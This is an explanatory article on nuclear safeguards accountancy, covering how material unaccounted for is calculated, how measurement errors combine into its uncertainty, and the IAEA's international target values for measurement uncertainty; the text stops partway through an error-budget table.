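# Material Unaccounted For: Statistical Tests for the Loss of a Significant Quantity

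## What is material unaccounted for, and why is it almost never zero?

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between the amount of nuclear material a plant's books show and the amount its staff find when they take stock. At plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, it is hardly ever zero, usually because scales and laboratory measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Theft, or diversion by a government that wanted a bomb, could produce the same difference.

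The term comes from nuclear safeguards, the technical checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states keep their commitments on nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA negotiates the resulting agreements on the basis of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Because the objective covers unknown purposes, inspectors need not prove that anyone is building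 a weapon.

Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the fundamental measure, complemented by containment (such as seals) and surveillance (such as cameras). Paragraph 30 requires the inspectors' technical conclusion to state how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, along with the limits of accuracy of that amount.

### How much material matters

In its safeguards glossary, which has no legal status but fixes the vocabulary of the field, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The current values are these:

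| Material | One significant quantity |
| --- | --- |
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

The first three rows are what the IAEA calls direct use material, which a weapon maker could use without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. The last two would need one of those steps, which is why the amounts are much larger. All the figures allow for the material that a weapon maker would unavoidably lose in converting and shaping it, and none is a critical mass (the least that sustains a chain reaction).

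What counts as "timely" depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, one to three weeks if it started from a pure compound such as plutonium oxide, and one to three months if the plutonium was still inside irradiated fuel. For low enriched uranium the estimate is three to twelve months.

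### One balance, worked through

Accountants of nuclear material draw a boundary around a plant or a part of one and call it a material balance area. The boundary has to be such that staff can determine the quantity in every transfer across it, and can determine the stock inside it when necessary. The material balance period is the time between two consecutive stocktakings. For that area and that period, the IAEA defines MUF as "the difference between book inventory and physical inventory":

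MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. "Receipts" covers every recorded increase and "shipments" every recorded decrease, including measured waste that the plant has thrown away. The opening and closing inventories are physical inventories, which staff have measured or estimated from measurements.

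Take an invented workshop that turns plutonium oxide powder into reactor fuel.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
| --- | --- |
| Opening physical inventory | 40.0 |
| Plus receipts of powder | 120.0 |
| Minus shipments of finished fuel | 115.0 |
| Minus measured waste | 0.5 |
| Book inventory | 44.5 |
| Closing physical inventory | 44.2 |
| MUF | +0.3 |

The books show 44.5 kg and the staff find 44.2 kg, so the MUF is +0.3 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative one an apparent gain. Some popular accounts reverse the signs, so it helps to check which convention a published figure uses before interpreting it. American practice calls the same quantity the inventory difference. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the manual for an accountancy program called MAPIT, gives it as input minus output minus the change in inventory, which is the same calculation with the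 terms rearranged.

The 44.2 kg then becomes the opening inventory of the next period. If the staff missed a can holding 0.3 kg during the stocktaking but count it in the next one, the next balance will show a gain of 0.3 kg, other things being equal. This gain offsets the 0.3 kg that the mistake added to the apparent loss in the first balance, so the error cancels when the two balances are added.

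The plant's operator measures the material and keeps the books, the state reports the balance to the IAEA, and the IAEA checks the figures with its own measurements. The IAEA cannot simply trust the operator's figures, because the state that reports them is also the party whose promise is being checked.

### Items and bulk material

The workshop has a MUF because its plutonium is loose. The IAEA describes material as being in item form when it comes in individually identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums. Most reactors and the stores for their fuel are item facilities, where each unit stays intact. Accountancy there means counting the units, reading their serial numbers, and using radiation measurements and seals to confirm that the contents are still inside. If forty assemblies came in and none left, there should be forty. MUF should be exactly zero, and any other value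 is a sign of a problem that somebody has to investigate, such as a mistake in the records.

A correct count proves only that forty objects are present. Someone diverting material could swap an assembly for a dummy without changing the count, so inspectors also have to test what the objects contain.

Bulk material is liquid, gas, powder, or a large number of small units that nobody identifies individually. Fuel pellets are treated as bulk material. They could in principle be counted, but plants account for them by weight. Bulk material is handled at plants for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, which recovers plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. The IAEA expects a non-zero MUF at these plants. Some plants handle both bulk material and separate items. It then often makes sense to draw one balance area around the powder and another around the finished assemblies, so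 that the uncertainty in measuring the powder does not affect the exact count of assemblies.

### Where the difference comes from

Any of five causes could account for the workshop's missing 0.3 kg.

Measurement error is the one cause of material unaccounted for that is always present. Every quantity in the balance comes from weighing, chemical analysis or counting radiation, and each of these can be wrong. A sample may not represent the can it came from, an instrument's calibration may have drifted, or a radiation count may have been too short to average out chance. Suppose the scale at the receiving dock reads a quarter of one per cent high. When the books show 120.0 kg received, only 119.7 kg came in, and the apparent loss of 0.3 kg is not real. Such errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles. At a plant that takes in eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of a tenth of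 one per cent in the receipts is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

Another cause is hold-up, the IAEA's name for material that remains in and around process equipment, piping, filters and adjacent work areas after a plant shuts down. Powder settles in glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves), and solutions leave a coating on the walls of pipes. Operators are supposed to declare hold-up as part of the inventory, but they mostly have to estimate it from models of the equipment, which is less certain than ordinary accountancy measurements. Cleaning and filter changes recover some of it, but some comes out only when the owner dismantles the plant. Undeclared hold-up affects the balance only if it changes between stocktakings. If 2 kg of undeclared powder sat in the ducts at both stocktakings, it cancels out, but an extra 0.3 kg that settled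 there between them appears as a loss. When cleaning later recovers that powder, the books show a gain.

Waste causes a similar problem because contaminated gloves, rags and spent filters carry small amounts of plutonium out of the process, and small amounts are hard to measure in a drum of rubbish. The IAEA's 1972 text addresses this in paragraph 32, under which each state should have procedures for evaluating "accumulations of unmeasured inventory and unmeasured losses". If the workshop had calculated its waste by subtraction, entering 0.8 kg because that was what the other figures left over, its MUF would have been zero and would have carried no information. A diverter could deliberately make the same kind of entry to hide missing material. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" when nobody has verified them.

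Clerical mistakes, such as copying a weight wrongly or entering a can twice, also contribute to MUF. A subtler mistake is to forget radioactive decay. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of 14.35 years and turns into americium, which the plutonium account does not include. If a tenth of the workshop's opening 40 kg were plutonium-241, about 0.19 kg of it would decay in a year. If the operator does not book that as a nuclear loss, it will appear in the MUF.

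Finally, someone may have taken the material, either an employee acting alone, which is theft, or the state itself, which is diversion. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" when the diverter removes material without falsifying anything. The closing inventory then shows less material than the books record, and the diverter relies on measurement uncertainty being large enough to mask the gap. This works better when the measurements are worse or the plant is larger.

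Nobody can tell these five causes apart from MUF alone, because it is a single sum to which each contributes kilograms, some positive and some negative. That leaves one equation with five unknowns. The contributions can also cancel. Had the receiving scale read low by 0.3 kg while an employee carried off 0.3 kg, the books would have shown 44.2 kg, the staff would have found 44.2 kg, and MUF would have been zero despite the theft. Separating the causes takes other evidence, such as the results of recalibrating a scale, cleaning out a duct, rechecking the waste drums, or reviewing the seals and camera recordings.

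### When a difference becomes an alarm

Almost every bulk balance shows some difference, so inspectors usually use a hypothesis test to decide which differences to investigate. The null hypothesis is that no material is missing and the true MUF is zero. From what is known about the instruments, the inspector calculates σMUF, the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone. The inspector then sets a threshold before looking at the result. If the observed MUF exceeds the threshold, the inspector rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant.

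The test can signal a loss when nothing is missing, or fail to signal one when material is missing. The chance of the first error is the false alarm probability. The detection probability is the chance that the test signals a real loss, and it is defined only for a loss of a stated size, because large losses are easier to detect than small ones.

In the workshop example, a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more real losses. The IAEA traditionally assumes that measurement error makes MUF follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose that its standard deviation here is 0.25 kg and that the inspector tests only for losses. With a threshold of 0.5 kg, about 2% of balances with no loss would raise an alarm, but the test would detect a real loss of 0.3 kg only about one time in five. With a threshold of 0.1 kg, it would detect that loss nearly four times in five, but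 about a third of balances with no loss would also raise an alarm.

Better measurement improves both. If the standard deviation were 0.05 kg, a threshold of 0.1 kg would again give false alarms about 2% of the time, and a loss of 0.3 kg would almost never go undetected. Sandia National Laboratories describe the same effect with two bell curves, one centred on zero and the other shifted by the loss. When the curves are wide, they overlap, and a single observed MUF could easily have come from either. The uncertainty of the balance limits every method of analysing a series of MUF values.

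In practice the IAEA keeps the false alarm probability small, and gives 1% as an example. Even at 1%, an inspectorate that closed a hundred balances a year would expect one false alarm a year if no material were stolen. Each false alarm means an inquiry at a plant where nothing has happened, and an awkward conversation with a government.

The IAEA's glossary also treats failing to reject the null hypothesis as equivalent to concluding that no diversion occurred. Most statisticians would object, because if a test is unlikely to detect a loss, a negative result is only weak evidence that there was none. The workshop's +0.3 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.25 kg and a threshold of 0.5 kg, would pass whether it came from an error in the scale or from theft.

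A significant MUF can also be misread. The calculated scatter includes random and systematic measurement errors but, as the IAEA specifies, excludes mistakes such as a wrongly copied figure. An alarm therefore means that measurement error of the expected size is an unlikely explanation. The cause could still be undeclared hold-up, unmeasured waste, a bookkeeping mistake, theft, or measurement errors that were underestimated.

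## How do measurement errors combine into an uncertainty on the balance?

The 0.25 kg given above for the workshop's σMUF was an assumption. A real plant has to calculate σMUF from the errors of all the weighings and analyses used in the balance. There may be thousands of these measurements, and σMUF depends mostly on whether their errors are shared or independent.

### The error model

Analysts usually describe a measurement as

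measured = true × (1 + R + S)

where R is the random error and S the systematic error, both as fractions of the true amount. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, explains how Sandia's accountancy program uses this model. Each measurement gets a new R, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation δR. S comes from another normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation δS, but it then keeps its value until someone recalibrates the instrument.

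Suppose S is +0.3% and staff measure two cans, each holding exactly 5 kg of plutonium. If R is −0.5% for the first can, the reading is 4.990 kg. If R is +0.2% for the second, the reading is 5.025 kg. After several hundred cans the random errors have nearly averaged out, but the average reading is still 0.3% too high.

S is the same for every can, but it still has a standard deviation because nobody knows its value. The IAEA's statistics manual for its inspectors (1982) treats S as a random value that is drawn once and then stays fixed. If staff find that a scale reads high, they correct for it, and δS describes the error that remains.

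The same error can count as random or systematic depending on how long a period the balance covers. If a laboratory's conditions drift from week to week, all the samples measured in one week share an error, which is systematic for a balance lasting a week. Over a year, that error takes about fifty different values and partly averages out. The IAEA calls this intermediate kind a short-term systematic error, and calls an error that lasts the whole balance period a long-term systematic error.

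The multiplicative form suits instruments whose error grows with the amount of material. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) points out that this is often true of radiation measurements on unopened containers. Scales are more likely to be wrong by a fixed number of grams, so the calculation for them uses the number of weighings instead of the number of kilograms.

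Most plutonium figures come from weighing the material or measuring its volume, taking a sample, and analysing the sample. Each of these three operations has its own R and S. The reference plant below uses a single R and S for all three together, which keeps the arithmetic short.

### Why shared errors grow faster

Take n batches, each holding x kg. Adding up the measured values gives

total = nx + x(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) + nxS

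The random errors are independent, so their variances add. The middle term therefore has variance nx²δR² and standard deviation √n × xδR. In the last term, a single number, S, multiplies the total, so the term's standard deviation is n × xδS. Measuring a hundred times as many batches therefore multiplies the random error, in kilograms, by ten and the systematic error by a hundred.

In a worked example in the IAEA's manual, a small reprocessing plant receives 40 batches of 10 kg of plutonium. On one batch, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.109 kg and the systematic error 0.044 kg. By the seventh batch, the systematic error in the total has a larger standard deviation than the random error. After all 40, the standard deviations are 0.69 kg for the random error and 1.76 kg for the systematic error.

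As measurements accumulate, the random error shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the total, and a plant with enough staff and money can make it negligible. The systematic error stays the same fraction of the total. On reducing it, the IAEA's manual says, "Merely making more measurements will not help."

### The variance of MUF, term by term

σMUF² is the variance of receipts minus shipments, plus the opening inventory, minus the closing inventory.

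**Receipts.** If the plant receives a total of X kg in n equal batches, the two error terms above give a variance of

X² × (δR²/n + δS²)

**Shipments.** The same formula applies to shipments, with their own total, number of batches and errors. Shipments are subtracted in the balance, but their variance is added because an unknown error is as likely to be positive as negative. Adding the variance assumes that receipts and shipments are measured with separate instruments and so do not share a systematic error.

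**Inventories.** Call the opening inventory C₀ and the closing inventory C₁, and suppose that staff measure both with the same instrument under the same calibration. Each has its own random error, but they share S. Their contribution to the error in MUF is

C₀(R₀ + S) − C₁(R₁ + S) = C₀R₀ − C₁R₁ + (C₀ − C₁)S

If the two systematic errors were independent, they would contribute (C₀² + C₁²)δS² to the variance. Because they are the same error with opposite signs, they also contribute a covariance term, −2C₀C₁δS². The sum is (C₀ − C₁)²δS², so the shared error acts only on the change in inventory. If the plant ends the period with as much material as it had at the start, the systematic error cancels.

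Putting the pieces together:

σMUF² = X²(δR²/n + δS²) for receipts
 + Y²(δR²/m + δS²) for shipments of Y kg in m batches
 + (C₀² + C₁²)δR² + (C₀ − C₁)²δS² for the inventories

The values of δR and δS differ from line to line. A plant with several types of receipts or shipments adds a line for each.

The cancellation in the inventories follows from a general rule. For random errors, the analyst squares each contribution and then adds the squares, but for an error that several amounts share, the analyst first adds the amounts, with the signs they have in MUF, and then squares the sum. If one instrument could measure both receipts and shipments under one calibration, its systematic error would act only on the difference between them, but this is rarely practical. In the IAEA's examples, the incoming powder and outgoing pellets are weighed on different scales and analysed by different methods,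 so their errors do not offset each other.

Bookkeeping rules can determine whether an error is shared. Another of the IAEA's examples is a plant that makes fuel from 240 tonnes of low enriched uranium a year. In one version, staff record the supplier's enrichment figures both when uranium arrives and when it leaves, and measure the finished fuel only to check those figures. The standard deviation of the balance for uranium-235 is then 6.0 kg. If staff record their own measurements of the finished fuel instead, it rises to 11.0 kg, because the supplier's error no longer appears on both sides of the balance and the plant's own error is added.

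A sealed can that sits in the store all year is the extreme case. If staff carry its recorded weight over from one stocktaking to the next, that weight appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the can adds nothing to MUF or its variance. The analyst has to leave such cans out of the calculation, or σMUF will be too large.

### A reference plant

A hypothetical plant, which later sections also use, takes in 1,000 kg of plutonium a year in 200 batches of 5 kg, measured with a random error of 0.5% and a systematic error of 0.3%. It ships 1,000 kg a year in another 200 batches, measured with a random error of 0.3% and a systematic error of 0.2%. Staff take stock once a year and find about 50 kg each time. They measure this as one item with a random error of 1%, and the systematic error cancels between successive inventories. The next section covers published uncertainties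 for real instruments, which vary widely with the material and method.

An error budget lists the sources of error in a total, their sizes, and how they combine. The table below gives the budget for this plant and for a larger one with eight times the throughput but the same batch size and inventory.

| Source of error | Calculation for the smaller plant | Variance at 1,000 kg a year (kg²) | Variance at 8,000 kg a year (kg²) |
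| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receipts, random | 200 × (0.5% of 5 kg)² | 0.125 | 1.0 |
| Receipts, systematic | (0.3% of 1,000 kg)² | 9 | 576 |
| Shipments, random | 200 × (0.3% of 5 kg)² | 0.045 | 0.36 |
| Shipments, systematic | (0.2% of 1,000 kg)² | 4 | 256 |
| Inventories, random | 2 × (1% of 50 kg)² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inventories, systematic | cancels | 0 | 0 |
| Total variance | | 13.67 | 833.86 |
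| σMUF | | 3.7 kg | 28.9 kg |

The systematic error in the receipts accounts for about two thirds of the variance at the smaller plant, and the two systematic errors together account for 95%. If staff measured every batch twice, with independent random errors, σMUF would fall by about 0.01 kg. If they halved the systematic error in the receipts, σMUF would fall from 3.7 to 2.6 kg.

At the larger plant the systematic share is 99.8%. σMUF is a little under 0.4% of throughput at both plants, so the larger plant's measurements are no worse in relative terms. But a significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium at either plant, and the larger plant's σMUF is more than three and a half times that.

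The budget applies random error to each batch separately. Shoman applies it to the total for the period, so the variance of receipts is X²(δR² + δS²), without the division by n. Bonner and colleagues do the same in a simplified example with one input stream and one output stream. This is correct if δR is the error of the whole period's total, as it would be if the plant measured everything at once. But the percentages given here are for single batches, so applying them to the total would raise the smaller plant's σMUF from 3.7 kg to 6.9 kg.

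Shoman tells users to reduce the error terms for several measurements of the same kind of material. Dividing the random variances by 200 brings the uncertainty back to 3.7 kg. Dividing the systematic variances as well would give 0.9 kg, which is far too small.

### Where better measurement pays

Systematic errors also dominate in the IAEA's examples, which are invented too but much more detailed. These errors make up about 82% of the variance at the reprocessing plant, 92% of the variance of total uranium at the uranium fuel plant, and 96% of the variance at a third plant, which makes mixed oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium.

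The mixed oxide plant receives 1,536 kg of plutonium a year as powder. Its staff weigh 768 cans, take 96 samples and analyse each sample twice. The random error of one analysis is 0.40%, which contributes 0.20 kg² to the variance when averaged over 192 analyses. The long-term systematic error of the same method is only 0.07%, but it contributes 1.16 kg². The variance for the whole plant is 10.7 kg², so σMUF is 3.3 kg.

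The IAEA then considers what happens if the plant stops analysing the incoming powder and assumes that it is always 87.5% plutonium by weight. That figure is known to be somewhat high, so the IAEA assigns it a systematic error of 0.25%, and σMUF rises to 4.8 kg. With a better constant of 87.2%, based on past data and with an error of 0.12%, σMUF is again 3.3 kg to one decimal place. In this example, analysing the powder for a year reduces σMUF almost no further than using a well-chosen constant. Unlike a constant, however, the analyses can reveal that somebody has diluted the powder in a can.

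The IAEA recommends using the budget to find out which errors limit the balance and where staff are measuring more than they need to. The systematic errors matter most but are hard to estimate, and a later section describes how analysts estimate them.

### What recalibration does

Recalibrating an instrument replaces its old systematic error with a new one. If staff do this at equal intervals, so that S takes k independent values during the year, each value applies to only 1/k of the material. The variance is then

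k × (X/k)² × δS² = X²δS²/k

Random errors behave the same way, with batches in place of calibration periods. The table shows the effect if staff recalibrate both the receipt and shipment instruments and each calibration replaces the whole systematic error.

| Calibration periods a year | σMUF at 1,000 kg a year | σMUF at 8,000 kg a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.7 kg | 28.9 kg |
| 2 | 2.7 kg | 20.4 kg |
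| 4 | 2.0 kg | 14.5 kg |
| 12 | 1.3 kg | 8.4 kg |

These figures are optimistic because some errors persist through recalibration. Each calibration compares the instrument with a reference material that has a certified plutonium content. If the certificate is wrong and staff keep using the same reference, every calibration repeats the error. Bonner and colleagues likewise note that errors in the values used for calibration remain part of the total uncertainty. A method of analysis that responds wrongly to an impurity will also keep doing so after recalibration.

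Suppose that half of the systematic variance at the reference plant comes from causes like these. Monthly recalibration would then reduce σMUF only to 2.8 kg, and no amount of recalibration would reduce it below 2.7 kg. At the larger plant, monthly recalibration would leave σMUF at 21 kg. At the IAEA's mixed oxide plant, the long-term errors contribute about twice as much variance as the short-term ones, although staff recalibrate some of the instruments during the year.

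Sharing the batches among several instruments of the same design has the same effect as recalibrating one instrument several times. In an IAEA example, staff replace a scale after weighing 640 kg of the year's powder, and the calculation treats the new scale as a recalibration of the old one.

However, recalibrating the inventory instrument between the two stocktakings increases the variance of the balance, because the opening and closing inventories no longer share a systematic error that cancels. With a systematic error of 1%, this would add 0.5 kg² to the reference plant's variance. That is small compared with the reduction from recalibrating the other instruments, but it would matter at a plant with a large inventory and a small throughput.

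An analyst therefore needs to know when the instruments were calibrated as well as how large the errors are. Version 1.4.6 of MAPIT, which Shoman's guide describes, assumes one calibration for the whole data set unless the user splits the data. Errors can also shift without anyone touching the instrument. Any systematic error that lasts beyond the end of a balance period correlates that balance with the next one, which affects the tests on series of balances.

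### What the formula leaves out

σMUF measures how far the observed MUF is likely to lie from what the IAEA's manual calls the true MUF, the value that perfect measurements would give. The causes of MUF other than measurement error all belong to the true MUF. They move the centre of the bell curve and leave its calculated width unchanged.

If 1 kg of new hold-up went unmeasured in a year, the reference plant's observed MUF would scatter around +1 kg instead of zero, while σMUF would stay at 3.7 kg. An unmeasured stream also shifts MUF, but the shift grows with throughput. A waste line that carries away 0.1% of the plutonium unrecorded would add 1 kg a year to the smaller plant's MUF and 8 kg to the larger plant's. Some biases are intermittent. A sampler on a liquid waste line may work properly most of the time but take unrepresentative samples when the process is upset. The IAEA gives this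 as an example of an error that is hard to model.

Once staff measure hold-up, it becomes another inventory in the formula, usually with a large error. Suppose the reference plant has 10 kg in its equipment at each stocktaking, and staff can measure it only to within 20%, with independent errors each time. This adds 8 kg² to the variance and raises σMUF from 3.7 to 4.7 kg. Croft and Gibbs (2018), in *Estimating the Uncertainty of the Change in Holdup Inventory*, warn that the amount of hold-up and its uncertainty can be large enough to completely dominate the smallest loss that accountancy can detect. Measuring hold-up is an old problem, and according to *2020 Workshop on Improving Holdup Monitoring in the US* (2025), it is still difficult at the US Department of Energy's processing facilities.

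Hold-up can be underestimated or overestimated. Searches tend to underestimate it because they miss some deposits. At Westinghouse's uranium fuel plant in Columbia, however, Coleman (2019), in *Resolution of an Inventory Difference Loss Trend Caused by Holdup Non-Destructive Assay*, traced an apparent loss that had built up for more than a decade to biased radiation measurements of air filter housings, which had overestimated the uranium by hundreds of kilograms a year. The plant improved its estimates by changing the statistical approach while keeping the same measurement method.

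One remedy is to design the plant so that the bias stays small. Sprouse, in *Designing New Nuclear Chemical Processing Plants for Safeguards Accountability*, proposes keeping the growth in hold-up below a tenth of the balance's measurement uncertainty. If that uncertainty means σMUF, the limit for the reference plant would be about 0.4 kg of new hold-up a year.

For existing plants, the IAEA's manual discusses adding an allowance for imperfect control to the calculated uncertainty, or judging each MUF against past values from plants with acceptable records. According to the manual, both approaches are difficult to apply objectively. An allowance makes it easier for a diverter to take material undetected. Past values are a poor standard if the plants they came from had undetected losses.

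The calculated σMUF can be wrong because the estimates of R and S are off, or because the analyst treated an assumed plutonium content as exact, which leaves out an error that can be larger than all the others. An operator who overstates the errors will get a larger σMUF, which makes a real loss look less significant. Inspectors can therefore compare the operator's figure with guideline values based on experience at similar plants and investigate any large difference.

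## What are the international target values for measurement uncertainty?

The reference plant's measurement errors, such as 0.5% random and 0.3% systematic for receipts, were invented. To find out what real instruments can achieve, analysts usually start from the international target values (ITVs), which are tables of random and systematic uncertainties for safeguards measurements, from weighing a can of powder to counting neutrons from a drum of waste. The current tables are in the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), technical report STR-368, Revision 1.1.

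An ITV is a pair of relative standard deviations, one random and one systematic, "associated with a single determination". Each is expressed as a percentage of the amount measured. A single determination is usually the analysis of one sample. Non-destructive assay measures radiation or heat from an item without taking a sample, so there it is one measurement of one item. A typical plant laboratory should be able to achieve the ITVs under nominal conditions, meaning ordinary working conditions with the kind of instrument and procedure that the IAEA describes for each entry. The IAEA intends the values to cover every source of measurement error, including unidentified sources.

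The IAEA calls the ITVs "a motivating goal" and a reference. They are not legal requirements, nor are they the best results that a laboratory could get under ideal conditions. *1987 Target Values for Uncertainty Components in Fissile Isotope and Element Assay* (Kuhn, De Bievre and colleagues, 1987) describes an early version as showing the state of the practice, not the state of the art. *「第4回保障措置の統計手法に関する技術会合」参加報告* (原, 加藤 and 髙村, 2021), a report by staff of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center on an IAEA meeting about safeguards statistics, describes a slightly higher standard. It places the ITVs between what routine work generally achieves and what a research laboratory could achieve by spending a lot of time on one sample. By that description, a plant can do competent routine work and still miss some of the targets.

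### From a European list to the present tables

INFCIRC/153 requires a plant's measurement system to conform to the latest international standards or to be equivalent in quality. In the 1970s the IAEA set expected uncertainties for a whole plant's material balance, but a laboratory could not use these to determine how well a particular method should perform. The European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) produced the first values for individual methods.

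| Edition | Publisher | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | ESARDA | First list, for destructive analysis (laboratory analysis of a sample) |
| 1983 | ESARDA | Revision after consulting plant laboratories and safeguards organisations |
| 1987 | ESARDA, with the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management | Values for the most important materials and common methods |
| 1988 | The same two bodies | Random errors from taking the sample |
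| 1993 | IAEA | Weighing, volume measurement and non-destructive assay |
| 2000 | IAEA | Revision after experience with the 1993 values |
| 2010 | IAEA | A column that combines the random and systematic parts |
| 2022 | IAEA | More prospective values, and a plan for continuous review |

The values became international after an advisory group recommended in 1988 that the IAEA work out its standards in more detail. The IAEA called a meeting of consultants in June 1991. According to *United States Role in the Formulation of the 1992 International Target Values* (Pietri, 1992), the consultants started from the existing target values and planned to publish in 1992. The IAEA published its first edition in March 1993.

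*International target values (ITV) 2020* (Norman, Binner and Balsley, 2019) explains that since then the values have come mainly from measurements at working plants. The IAEA keeps a database, going back more than 30 years, whose records each pair an operator's declared value with an inspector's measurement of the same material. Its analysts estimate initial values from the differences, using the methods described in the next section. Experts from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review these estimates and agree on the final figures. For the 2022 edition, they did so at an online meeting from 31 May to 17 June 2021.

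Some countries also check the values against their own data. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center set up a working group in 2018, which compared the 2010 values with results from Japanese inspections and laboratory quality checks. It also asked the country's enrichment, reprocessing and fuel plants for comments. The center presented its proposed changes at a meeting in November 2020. 原 and colleagues report that a participant there said only Japan had contributed such data.

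The experts agreed in 2000 to revise the tables about every ten years. *International Target Values* (Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA has now replaced this cycle with a continuous review. A network of more than 100 experts can update a value or add a method whenever needed. There seems to be no public announcement of a table revised in 2025 or 2026, but values can now change without a new edition, so anyone using them should check the IAEA's ITV website first.

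The 2022 edition is also unfinished. Its glossary and its appendix on how to use the tables consist of the words "In preparation".

### How to read an entry

Each entry gives a random part, a systematic part and the two combined, under the heading "ITV". Each value is one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them will be larger than the value in the table.

| Measurement | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Combined (%) |
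| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volume in an accountability tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume in an accountability tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Plutonium content of a sample, isotope dilution in a hot cell | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Plutonium oxide in a can, neutron counting | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Clean mixed oxide scrap, neutron counting | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
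| Plutonium in a waste drum, neutron counting | 10.0 | 5.0 | 11.2 |

For the balance, the random and systematic parts of the uncertainty are 0.02% each, or 2 g each for a 10 kg can. Their combined value is √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028%, which rounds to 0.03%. The IAEA assumes that staff choose a scale on which the item's gross weight is between 50% and 100% of the full range. A 5 kg can on a 20 kg scale does not meet this condition, so its percentage error is likely to be larger.

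**The tanks.** An accountability tank is where a reprocessing plant measures the fuel it has just dissolved. An instrument called an electromanometer measures the pressure of the liquid, and staff calculate the volume from the pressure, the density, the temperature and a calibration of the tank. The row for new plants applies to a full tank in a recently built, large-throughput facility. Staff must have calibrated the tank carefully at a stable temperature, and the liquid must be well mixed. The row for older plants covers tanks whose designers did not have precise volume measurement in mind. The random error there is six times as large, although the measurement method is the same. (For the new tanks, 0.05% and 0.1% combine to 0.11%, not the printed 0.12%.)

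In isotope dilution mass spectrometry, the analyst adds a known amount of a reference material with a different isotopic composition, called a spike, to the sample. The analyst then calculates how much plutonium the sample contained from the change in the isotope ratio. For undiluted material in a glove box, the target uncertainties are 0.15% random and 0.1% systematic. Both rise to 0.3% if staff dilute the sample or the spike in a hot cell, a shielded enclosure where they handle highly radioactive samples by remote control.

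These figures cover only the analysis. To find the plutonium in a can of oxide, staff must also weigh the can and take a sample. With titration, another chemical method, the targets for the three steps combine to about 0.24%. Neutron counting has a larger combined target of 1.1%, but staff do not have to open the can. The counter detects neutrons that arrive together because they come from the same fission. Most of these come from plutonium-240, so calculating the total plutonium also requires the isotopic composition.

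Dirty scrap contains more impurities than clean scrap, which can go straight to recycling. For dirty mixed oxide scrap, the sampling table gives a random error of 10%, because a few grams may not represent the whole container, and a laboratory analysis accurate to 0.2% cannot reduce that error. A more elaborate neutron counter that measures the whole container has a combined target of 5.1%, which is better than analysing one sample. For clean scrap, sampling has a random error of only 1%, so chemical analysis is still the better choice.

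The US Department of Energy at first left process, scrap and recycle material out of its own target values. *The DOE Target Value Program and Performance Requirements* explains that the quality of measurements of these materials depends more on the particular process and material.

**Waste.** Measuring plutonium with a waste drum counter relies on the assumptions that the drum's contents are uniform and the plutonium is evenly spread, and both are often false for real waste. Operators correct for the contents by placing a known neutron source next to the drum and measuring how the count changes. The remaining uncertainty is large, but it applies to small amounts of plutonium. If a plant discards 100 drums a year with 20 g of plutonium in each, the systematic error in the total is 100 g and the random error is 20 g.

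Neutron counting seems to have improved little in thirty years. At a 1993 ESARDA workshop in Italy, specialists put the typical uncertainty at 1–2% for pure material, 3–5% for impure scrap and 5–10% for waste drums. These ranges are close to or slightly below the present targets, although the figure for pure material excluded the uncertainty in the isotopic composition.

### The uncertainty of one input batch

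To measure a batch of dissolved fuel, a reprocessing plant needs several of these entries together:

plutonium = volume × density × plutonium content by weight

Suppose that the accountability tank holds 2,500 litres of solution with a density of 1.3 kg per litre, and that each kilogram of solution contains 1.54 g of plutonium. The batch then contains 5.0 kg of plutonium, the same as a batch at the reference plant. Staff find the plutonium content by drawing a sample and analysing it, so the budget has four sources of error. With the targets for a new tank and for isotope dilution with undiluted material, it looks like this:

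| Source of error | Random (%) | Systematic (%) | Both parts, squared and added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| Density | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| Sampling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1300 |
| Laboratory analysis | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0800 |
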